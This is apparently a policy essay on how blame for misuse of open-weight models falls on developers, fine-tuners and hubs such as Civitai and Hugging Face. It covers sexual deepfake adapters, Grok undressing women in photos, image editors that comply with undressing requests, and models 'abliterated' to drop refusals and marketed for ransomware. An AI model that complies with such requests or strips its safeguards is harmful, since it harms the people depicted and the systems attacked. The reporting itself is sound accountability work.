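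The timing doesn't fit well either. Meta closed its weights 17 months after the ChatBIT report, and it released another open model in between. By the time it closed them, it had spent heavily on a new AI laboratory, which gave it an obvious commercial reason to keep the results to itself. Its return to open weights also has a commercial explanation. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

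The second reading, that scrutiny changed what Meta said but not its releases, is closer to the truth. In 2023 the company defended openness as good science. By August 2026 it was presenting American open models as the way to beat Chinese ones, and Zuckerberg was arguing in *The Future is for Everyone* that the greater danger lay in concentrating AI in a few institutions. The Chinese threat, which critics had cited against open release, had become one of Meta's main arguments for it. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption as a good thing, which suggests that the criticism over ChatBIT no longer troubles Meta much.

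Still, the second reading leaves out the extra safety training that Meta actually carried out. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with this training added, and that the training lowered its score on a widely used capability index by about one point. If so, Meta accepted a slightly worse score in a very competitive market to make its open model safer. No publicly named risk prompted this, but Meta was plausibly motivated in part by a general worry about what people might do with open weights and about the press then questioning Meta.

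Meta said it aimed to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". That would help when a deployer runs the model unmodified and without filters. Meta also encouraged developers to tune the model further, but its announcement gives no result on whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day, introduced software support for fine-tuning the model.

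## Who was blamed for sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion derivatives?

Sexual deepfakes, meaning fabricated sexual images of real people, have a great many victims, most of them women and girls, whereas nobody showed that ChatBIT had hurt anyone. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the harm to a handful of open-weight models. The best known is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022 with academic and commercial partners. Unlike EleutherAI, Stability AI was a business, with customers and investors it could lose.

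### How an adapter depicts a real person

Developers train an image generator like Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to captioned images and adjusting the model until it can remove the noise. The trained model can then produce a new picture from only random noise and a caption.

Such a model can draw a convincing image of an invented person but not of a particular private individual. An adapter trained on photographs of one person is a separate file that lets the model draw that person on request. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found adapters whose makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and the training can take minutes on a good home computer.

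The adapter supplies a likeness, and the base model supplies the rest of the picture, including the body. If the base model was trained on pornography, an adapter made from somebody's holiday photographs may be enough to produce a sexual image of them. Otherwise, someone first has to train it to depict nudity, which takes more work, although they can then share the result with everyone else.

### Counting the derivatives

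Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on the model hub Civitai. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were adapters. They then examined 15,349 of the more widely used derivatives of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs. From the names and descriptions, they judged that about 2,080 were intended to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96% depicted women, and all but 197 were on Civitai.

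These figures measure the supply of tools better than they measure abuse. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and some of the downloaded models must have been used for harmless pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". But they had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages while hosting models that could make them. The near-absence of men also suggests that many users wanted sexual images. Not all of the women were famous, and one person in the "Celebrity" category had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

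A second team, Wagner and Cetinic (2025), arrived at almost the same count. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, they analysed records of about 230,000 Civitai models and 40 million images, and put the number of deepfake adapters at some 33,000, or about 15% of all adapters. The share of images above the site's mildest rating rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Not all of these images are pornographic, since the next rating up covers revealing clothes and some violence. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a claim by Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, reported by the technology news site 404 Media, that less than 20% of the content was "PG-13 or above".

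Civitai also ran a marketplace, called Bounties, where users could pay one another to make models and pictures. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women and 31 men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but a buyer can request an adapter without saying how they will use it. Bounties paid about six dollars on average, so money is unlikely to have been what kept Civitai from acting.

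### Stability AI's filtered model

ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published days before Stable Diffusion's full release, warned that the model lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2, OpenAI's private image generator, from depicting public figures. Stability AI supplied a filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of individuals on a large scale.

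Stability AI did not control Stable Diffusion alone. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited the work to a team led by Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 by itself. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, then wrote in *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the model's page, that Stability AI wanted the model taken down as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI dropped the request.

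Several people in that thread guessed that Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back to make pornographic deepfakes harder to create. They may have been right, but the takedown request concerned ownership, so it is weak evidence of a safety motive. One user complained that Runway had kept the Stable Diffusion name because everyone associated it with Stability AI, and asked, "Who's even heard of runway?" If most people made the same association, Stability AI stood to take much of the blame for a release it had tried to stop.

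A month later Stability AI published version 2.0, after removing sexual images from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the reason was child abuse. People could use an open model that draws both children and sex to combine them, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and means sexual or gory material.) Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to depict celebrities and to imitate particular living artists.

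Many users were furious. Some expected other people to undo the change, and Creative Bloq quoted one who told others not to worry because "you'll be able to generate your favorite celeb naked soon". But most stayed with the older versions. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexually tagged derivatives of versions 1.x on Civitai and only 186 of versions 2.x.

That drop is partly due to version 2's general unpopularity, not only to filtering. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues give imply that non-sexual derivatives also fell, from roughly 76,000 for versions 1.x to about 930 for 2.x. The sexual share of all derivatives halved, from about a third to a sixth, and most of the rest of the drop came from people not building on version 2 at all. They also had little reason to repair it while they could download version 1.5 for free. If no earlier version had still been available, someone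 would probably have repaired it.

Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images after the backlash. The company published no details of how it had handled such images in the training data for SDXL, its next major model, released in July 2023. But Civitai users made 19,015 sexual derivatives of SDXL, about two for every three non-sexual ones, a higher proportion than for versions 1.x. The argument from reputation assumes that a developer loses customers by being careless, but Stability AI had lost them over its precautions, which had also annoyed people who wanted to imitate a favourite artist's style.

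Since 31 July 2025, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has banned all sexually explicit content, even for people who run the weights on their own machines. Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would therefore remove fewer than 6,000 images and stop offering 563 derivatives in its own image generator, although users could still download them. The restrictions covered Stability AI's newer models, which Civitai's users had mostly ignored, but not version 1.5 or SDXL, the two that people used to make sexual deepfakes. So the ban can't have protected many women, though it may help the company when journalists or regulators ask questions.

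### Runway and Black Forest Labs

Runway kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face until August 2024. By then, Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images in LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and had identified an older, lightly filtered version of the model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley asked Runway why that version was still publicly available. Runway took it down days later and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that Harris's question contributed to the removal.

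Runway was fairly obscure and had moved on to other products, yet one well-aimed inquiry was apparently enough to make it comply. But it gave up very little by doing so. Hawkins and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2024, found that people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, presumably from copies that others had uploaded.

Black Forest Labs, founded by several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, including Esser and Rombach, is a more troubling case. It released Flux in August 2024, and the number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped that month. In the Oxford sample, 29% of Flux derivatives depicted identifiable people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion derivatives. Among Flux adapters on Civitai, the share had reached 44% by December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better pictures and easier customisation,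 which are also the ordinary reasons for choosing an image model.

*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the press release for a study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), names neither Black Forest Labs nor Stability AI. It mentions Flux and Stable Diffusion only in the notes for editors, but includes Civitai in the list of key findings. The paper itself names both developers, but its most specific recommendations are that the hubs enforce their rules, ban prolific uploaders and ask for evidence of consent. The researchers also observe, correctly, that fine-tuning makes it difficult for the developer of an open model to prevent deepfakes completely, but Black Forest Labs could still have made them harder to produce.

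### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai was easier to blame because it hosted the files, displayed them under the names of the women they depicted, and sold the virtual currency that users spent on the site. When Civitai launched its marketplace, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one request was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

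Civitai made small concessions. On the day 404 Media published one of its investigations, the site's own image generator began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for content depicting real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting them. Neither measure affected the thousands of celebrity adapters available for download.

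Civitai's payment companies had more influence. 404 Media had criticised one of them, Stripe, for serving the site when Stripe's own rules excluded adult content. In 2025, pressure from payment processors led Civitai to ban several kinds of pornography, stop people earning money from depictions of real people, and make such depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and would pause card payments from 23 May.

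Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced that the company would remove every model and image of a real person. It told users that this was a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment partners and had to happen that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a newly signed American law against publishing non-consensual intimate imagery. It did not mention the Oxford study published two weeks earlier or any of the journalism.

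Reputation probably did play a part, but indirectly, through the payment company. Readers of 404 Media were never going to boycott Civitai in large numbers, and many of the site's users wanted the content the reporters were complaining about. A payment company has millions of other clients and no attachment to this one, so dropping it is the easy choice once the payment company's name appears in such a story. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, soon also restricted pornography and celebrity models for the same reason.

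The ban was also crude, covering fully clothed pictures and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played the part. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users re-uploaded some 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. But the ban removed most of a very large collection of models from the site where people looked for them, which no base developer had managed.

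The same pressure probably could not have worked on Stable Diffusion itself. Civitai needed card payments to sell memberships and image generation, but people can generally download old base models for free. A payment processor that cut off Stability AI would have interrupted its sales of licences and online access without affecting any copies of version 1.5.

### Could the developers have foreseen it?

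Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what people do with their models if they train a realistic video generator without effectively filtering out sexual material, add no adequate safeguards afterwards, and publish the weights. A developer who did this in 2025 could have foreseen the harm from three years of experience with image models, and methods for reducing it already existed.

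Researchers examined ten popular open-weight video models to see what their developers had done about sexual content. Alibaba's Wan models accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual derivatives on Civitai and an archive of deleted Civitai material, compared with 41% of the results for other derivatives. Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1 has one sentence on filtering sexual training data. None of the ten developers reported testing what sexual content people could restore by fine-tuning. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one short reply, which was not from Alibaba.

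A developer's silence about safeguards doesn't prove that it neglected them, and the researchers read only documents in English. They also point out that a developer is easier to criticise if it describes its safeguards than if it publishes nothing. Alibaba said almost nothing, which seems to have protected it from criticism about as well as EleutherAI's candour about GPT-J protected EleutherAI.

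Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the paper, had told US senators that developers cannot know acceptable uses in advance. Her testimony is compatible with the paper, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general language model, but by 2025 anyone releasing a realistic video generator knew about this use. Stability AI has a somewhat better excuse for its August 2022 release, though not a complete one, since it supplied a filter for explicit images and so presumably expected some people to make them.

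The usual reply is that the people who make and use the adapters are responsible. In the Hugging Face thread about version 1.5, one user argued that abusers were a minority, that the technology could no longer be contained, and that the law should pursue abusers instead of restricting the model. This is largely right about individual guilt, since somebody chose each woman, gathered her photographs and published the adapter. Hawkins and colleagues found that only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models on Civitai, one of which had uploaded 975.

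The base model's developer can be blamed as well as the adapter makers. A developer can foresee that a few thousand people will misuse its model, and can still decide whether to make that easy for them. Blaming the uploaders also does little to prevent further harm, because many of them are anonymous.

The genie argument is stronger. If version 1.5 is available forever, a cautious successor may prevent nothing. Kamachee and colleagues answer that small obstacles still deter casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy, in which removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. This supports action by hubs better than filtering by developers, because removing a file from a hub hinders every visitor, while filtering a base model hinders people only until one competent person publishes a version that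 gets round it. The genie argument was also weaker for video in 2025 than for still images, because video had no long-established equivalent of version 1.5.

### Grok, where one firm ran everything

Elon Musk's company xAI trained the Grok model, ran the Grok app and owned X, the social network where Grok posted its pictures. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. In a revised version of their paper, Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. X limited some of the images that month. There was no fine-tuner or independent hub to share the blame with xAI.

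| Party | Starting point | Main change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Released Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Filtered version 2.0's training data, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Runway | Released version 1.5, October 2022 | Withdrew its copy, August 2024 | 22 months |
| Civitai | Hosted its first celebrity model, November 2022 | Banned models of real people, May 2025 | 30 months |
| xAI | Mass misuse of Grok, late December 2025 | Limited some images, January 2026 | Weeks |

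xAI moved fastest once the scandal broke, but the surprise in the table is Stability AI. It was the base developer, the party that diffuse blame should have sheltered, and it acted two and a half years before Civitai's ban. Its trouble was that the people it depended on disliked the result, and within a year it had apparently reversed course.

Clear responsibility did not make xAI careful beforehand either. Kamachee and colleagues note that the company had deliberately allowed Grok to produce sexual video, and they cite a 2025 news report that Grok would remove women's clothes in public posts. The later fix was also incomplete, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found sexualised deepfakes still on the platform.

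The comparison can't isolate the effect of blame, because xAI also had far more control over its model than Stability AI had, and Grok's pictures were unusually visible. They appeared publicly on X, where the women in them could see what had happened and who had made the tool. But someone who runs an adapter at home can keep the result hidden until he decides to share it.

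## Do model hubs take the blame for the models they host?

When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, some of its users moved the files to Hugging Face, where reporters found them. The files could do more damage to Hugging Face's reputation than to Civitai's, because Civitai was already known for pornography, while Hugging Face presented itself as the ethical company in AI and had universities and large firms among its users.

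### What Hugging Face does for a derivative

A fine-tuner who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face gets storage and a page to describe the model, show sample outputs and answer questions. Hugging Face's software then ranks the model in search results. Visitors can also try many models in Spaces, small apps opened in a web browser. Anyone can write a Space, but Hugging Face usually supplies the computers that run it. There were 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

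Hugging Face has much more control over a Space than over a model file, because downloaded copies of a file remain after the company removes it. If it switches off a Space, that app stops working for everyone, including the many users who would not know how to run a model at home. Hugging Face therefore has nearly as much control over Spaces as a developer has over a model whose weights it keeps private.

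Hugging Face's rankings also affect other people's reputations. Programmers choosing a model look at its rank and download count, so a high position works as a recommendation even if no employee has opened the file. The drawback for Hugging Face is that a vile model near the top of a search looks like something the company chose.

Hugging Face's community policy, in place for years, bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a central value. The company has been able to restrict access to individual models since the GPT-4chan affair of 2022.

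### The files from Civitai

By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face that Civitai had banned. The uploaders had organised on Discord and shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that copied models to the site in batches. They gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody browsing the site could tell whom a model depicted. Anyone looking for a particular woman could use a separate website, which showed sample pictures and linked to the disguised file.

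Hugging Face could have found these files too. The reporter located them with a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic, the researchers who had catalogued Civitai. The spreadsheet listed each deleted model with its SHA256 hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name. An uploader can avoid a match by changing the file slightly, but these uploaders apparently had not, since their own index used the same hashes.

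The policy was less helpful because it did not expressly forbid models that reproduce a real person's likeness, and such models produce sexual images only when a user asks for them. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin and could be used for satire, but the great majority depicted female celebrities.

Later that month, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published by the AI news site Transformer, described files for which there was no such excuse. Dozens of adapters had openly pornographic names. One, which had been on the site for almost five months, was meant for making sexual pictures of an actress who looked like a teenager in the samples. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, the company removed some of the models but left others up, and did not ban the handful of accounts that had uploaded most of them. Its head of communications said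 that the team was always working to identify such content and encouraged people to report it. Hugging Face executives had earlier written in Teen Vogue that for deepfake pornography "responsibility lies with society as a whole", but the company was able to delete the files itself.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had more success. In November 2025 it announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child abuse material. Every account holder must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use uploaded models to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it learns of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

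Base developers have accounts too, so the new duty applies to Alibaba as well as to anonymous hobbyists. On paper, Hugging Face had passed some of the pressure on to the companies whose models it hosts, but there is no sign that it has used the rule against any of them.

### Three tests by AI Forensics

The most thorough criticism is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published on 28 July 2026 by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Bouchaud and Semenzin first looked for safeguards in the Spaces. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then used a language model to analyse the code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 image and video Spaces, only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked the user's instructions or uploaded pictures. Most of those few used the explicit-image filter that came with Stable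 Diffusion. Some people were still leaving that filter on four years after Stable Diffusion's release, which slightly strengthens the case for base developers supplying such safeguards.

A Space without a filter might still be harmless if its model refused such requests, so the researchers tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word instruction to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Nine is a small sample, but these were the models a visitor was most likely to come across.

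Finally, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, recording each request and returning only an error message. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, almost always a woman, and 6.7% (about 53 requests) targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. I doubt that it is one.

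*(Correction: the last sentence should read: "That is doubtful.")*

Every user got an error message, and people who wanted a nude picture may have reworded their requests more often than people who wanted to remove a background. The researchers did not record accounts, to protect privacy, so a few people could have sent many of the requests. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The test does show that visitors to Hugging Face make such requests often and without encouragement.

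Only 3.6% of the requests involved anyone recognisable, whereas the adapters on Civitai largely depicted celebrities. An image editor needs no adapter, because the user supplies the likeness by uploading a photograph. Nobody has to gather photographs of a woman and train a model on them, so there is one less person involved, and it matters more whether the image model itself refuses.

### Senator Hassan's letter

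Two days after the report, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to ask how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In her fourth question, she asked what roles Hugging Face, the operator of a Space, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider each had in preventing misuse. She put this question only to Hugging Face, but it was better than what most of the press asked, because more than one party may have been able to prevent the harm.

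Hugging Face had already given Wired a partial answer, which Hassan quoted. It acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, attributing the failure mainly to those developers. It also said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

That may be true, since Spaces run code written by thousands of people. But there are other ways to catch a bad Space. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced on the web page of its project *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The group had run it on Hugging Face's Spaces and automatically found some that could. Hugging Face could test its most popular Spaces the same way and suspend the ones that fail, without reading users' prompts.

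Hassan wanted answers from Hugging Face by 20 August, but neither side appears to have published any. In France, the high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### Models marketed for cyberattacks

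Hacking is a harder subject for a hub because defenders of computer systems use many of the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face has reason to care about both uses. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models were behind an autonomous cyberattack on the platform.

In early October Hugging Face removed a derivative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that its weights had been edited to stop it refusing requests and that it was recommended for attacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still on the site in November. The same uploader was offering another abliterated GLM-5.3, to anyone who accepted some conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Somebody else's GLM-5.3 derivative was described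 as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it producing ransomware. These were among thousands of models on the site without their original safeguards. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

The policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This leaves unclear whether it covers a model that never refuses anything, since such a model was not necessarily designed for break-ins. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". That defence is reasonable for a general uncensored model but weak for one whose makers advertise its ransomware.

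The code-hosting site GitHub has more explicit criteria for judging AI tools under its synthetic media rules. It considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation, links to other sites and the help its maintainers give. These criteria are sensible, but uploaders write most of the evidence themselves. Hugging Face removed the model with an attack in its name but left up a similar one from the same person. The obvious lesson for uploaders is to choose less revealing names, as Civitai's archivists had realized a year earlier.

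A hub could instead test what a model can do, but this would involve the base developers. Stokel-Walker reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and another in which it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed. A hub that judged models by ability would have to decide what to do about GLM-5.3 itself, and would have reason to question its developer, Z.ai. A hub can avoid this as long as it judges models by what the uploader apparently intended.

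### Which base developers did anyone name?

| Source | Whom it criticised or questioned | Base models it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, July 2025 | Hugging Face and the uploaders | None |
| Transformer, July 2025 | Hugging Face and the uploaders | BigLust and ReallyBigLust, the pornographic image generators that most of the adapters were made for |
| Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026 | Hugging Face, for its lack of moderation | Stable Diffusion, for its filter; GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4, as research tools |
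| Joint Economic Committee, July 2026 | Hugging Face | None |
| Stokel-Walker, November 2026 | Hugging Face | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek, as models that others had altered |

Some of the coverage went further and treated the models as Hugging Face's own. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor does so in its title, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The summary published with Moon's *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (2026) said that most of "its models" would generate such images, but the researchers had tried nine out of nearly three million.

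These investigators had set out to study the hub, which may be why it seemed to draw blame away from base developers. Kamachee and colleagues set out to study the developers of video models and criticised those developers. Still, Hugging Face is an easy subject because it has a searchable site, public counts of downloads and likes, a written policy that critics can compare with its conduct, and a press office.

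AI Forensics may also have had a good reason not to name the nine models it tested, since it worried about helping people find them. But without the names, readers cannot tell whether the seven models that complied did so when their original developers released them, or only after fine-tuners removed their refusals. In the first case, nobody asked a base developer why it had published a popular image editor that would undress a woman on request.

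Base developers might not have been blamed even if Hugging Face had been less prominent. No hub was involved in the Chai chatbot case, and EleutherAI still largely escaped criticism. For the deepfake adapters, the most likely alternative targets were a few anonymous uploaders, so the hub probably took blame that would otherwise have fallen on them or on nobody. The cyberattack models are different because their titles usually include the base model's name, and Stokel-Walker listed GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

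### What Nvidia's purchase could change

Five weeks after the AI Forensics report, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) puts that at some 86 times the company's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. A year earlier, Transformer had given Hugging Face's valuation as more than $4.5 billion. The summer's headlines evidently did not deter Nvidia, though nobody knows what it would have paid without them. The deal should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). The lower price in that title excludes up to $1 billion for retaining staff.

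Nvidia has more to lose than Hugging Face because it is far larger and better known, and headlines about deepfakes would name it. It can also afford moderators. Hugging Face's revenue is about $50 a year for each model it hosts, which has to cover all its other costs as well as moderation. In its announcement, Nvidia listed "safety" and model evaluation among the things it could help improve, but didn't say what it would do.

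On the other hand, Nvidia wants open models to spread. One investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* estimated that seven companies supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several big customers are developing their own chips. Cheap open models would help thousands of smaller firms become customers. Nusca's *It’s official* (2026) describes open-weight models as a core source of future revenue for Nvidia. Delangue and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also signed a letter urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them.

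These two motives conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia needs people to use powerful base models, but it probably earns little from apps that digitally undress women. Scandals over such apps also help people who want to restrict open models, and Nvidia listed such restrictions as a risk in its filing on the deal. Nvidia is therefore likely to remove the sexual material but be much more reluctant to act against a capable base model, whatever people do with it.

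Nvidia is also a base developer, with more than 500 models on Hugging Face. Once the deal closes, it will own the site that ranks its models against everyone else's. If a derivative of an Nvidia model does harm, Nvidia will be both the base developer and the host, and will find it harder to blame someone else. But if it removes a competitor's model for being dangerous, people will suspect its motives. It has also promised to support open models "from every model builder", which could make it slow to remove a dangerous one.

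### Hubs as gatekeepers

Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, wants regulators to act against the consumer apps, the underlying models and the sites that host them. Her agency compares the hosting sites to app stores. The comparison works well for Spaces, which Hugging Face can turn off, but less well for files, where the company controls little beyond how easily people find a model.

A small fraction of models account for nearly all downloads, so hubs could cover most visitors by checking the popular ones, even if they can reasonably object that nobody could inspect all three million. In the Civitai case, one reporter with a spreadsheet found 5,000 banned files, and a few accounts had uploaded much of the worst material. Hugging Face's size is an excuse for missing an obscure file, but not for leaving models up after a journalist has sent in their addresses.

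The strength of the dual-use objection depends on the model. Security staff need models that will discuss attacks, and even Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how to remove refusals this way, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says that criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that this is still quite different from offering the result to everybody. A hub could keep such models and ask people to identify themselves before downloading one. It is much harder to think of a legitimate reason for an app that digitally undresses whoever is in a photograph without checking that they consent.

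Hubs also want to be neutral, because rival developers all have to trust them. This is a fair reason for clear rules and a right of appeal, but a weaker one for doing nothing, since a site that ranks models already chooses between them.

The more serious worry is that banned models move to other sites. Civitai's ban is the best evidence for this, but it also suggests that many models are lost in the move. 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and that just over 5,000 had appeared on Hugging Face about two months later. Others may have gone elsewhere or been added since. The ones on Hugging Face had meaningless names and were hard to find without the archivists' index. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles like these to deter casual offenders. Spaces are harder to move than files, because whoever reopens one has to find somebody else to pay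 for the computers.

Hugging Face could also pressure base developers directly. It could try the six-word instruction on every popular image-editing model and move those that comply down its default ranking. A developer would probably notice if programmers stopped finding its new model, while it can easily ignore a critical report that does not name it.

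## Can a derivative be traced to its base model?

People can blame a base developer only if they know that the derivative came from that developer's model. They find out when the fine-tuner declares it, either voluntarily or because a licence requires it, or when somebody works it out from the model itself. Some fine-tuners put the base model's name in the derivative's title, as with the altered cyberattack models on Hugging Face, but others leave it out.

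### What model pages record

A model on Hugging Face normally has a model card, a text file that describes it. The card's machine-readable header has a field for the base model, and if the uploader fills it in, anyone can follow the link to that model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used this field in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* to trace the ancestors of 148,729 models with at least one "like". This method misses any derivative with an empty field, because an original model has no base to declare and so looks the same.

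Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse empty. They predicted the missing entries from each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load the model. This raised the number of family chains they could follow, method by method, from 31,795 to 131,788. Some of the predictions will be wrong, but an uploader can't easily leave out the configuration file, and it can contain the base model's name. The first line of the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot still has the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

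A reporter is more likely to read the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that lists the model names in a card's text, ignoring the header. It found the correct base in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, and in those cases the base was nearly always the first name mentioned. All the test cases were derivatives with a recorded parent, so the rate for derivatives in general is probably lower.

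Model cards get shorter and more formulaic the further a model is from its base, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from their base.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, read the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models. All but two models had a card, but how much it covered was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. Their main worry is what they call hidden heritage, where a developer may train a model on another model's outputs, or have another model grade its answers, without disclosing it. Users then cannot tell which model's refusal habits it has picked up. The researchers propose a standard form for reporting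 the base model and its version, any merging, the source of synthetic training data, and new safety tests after each change.

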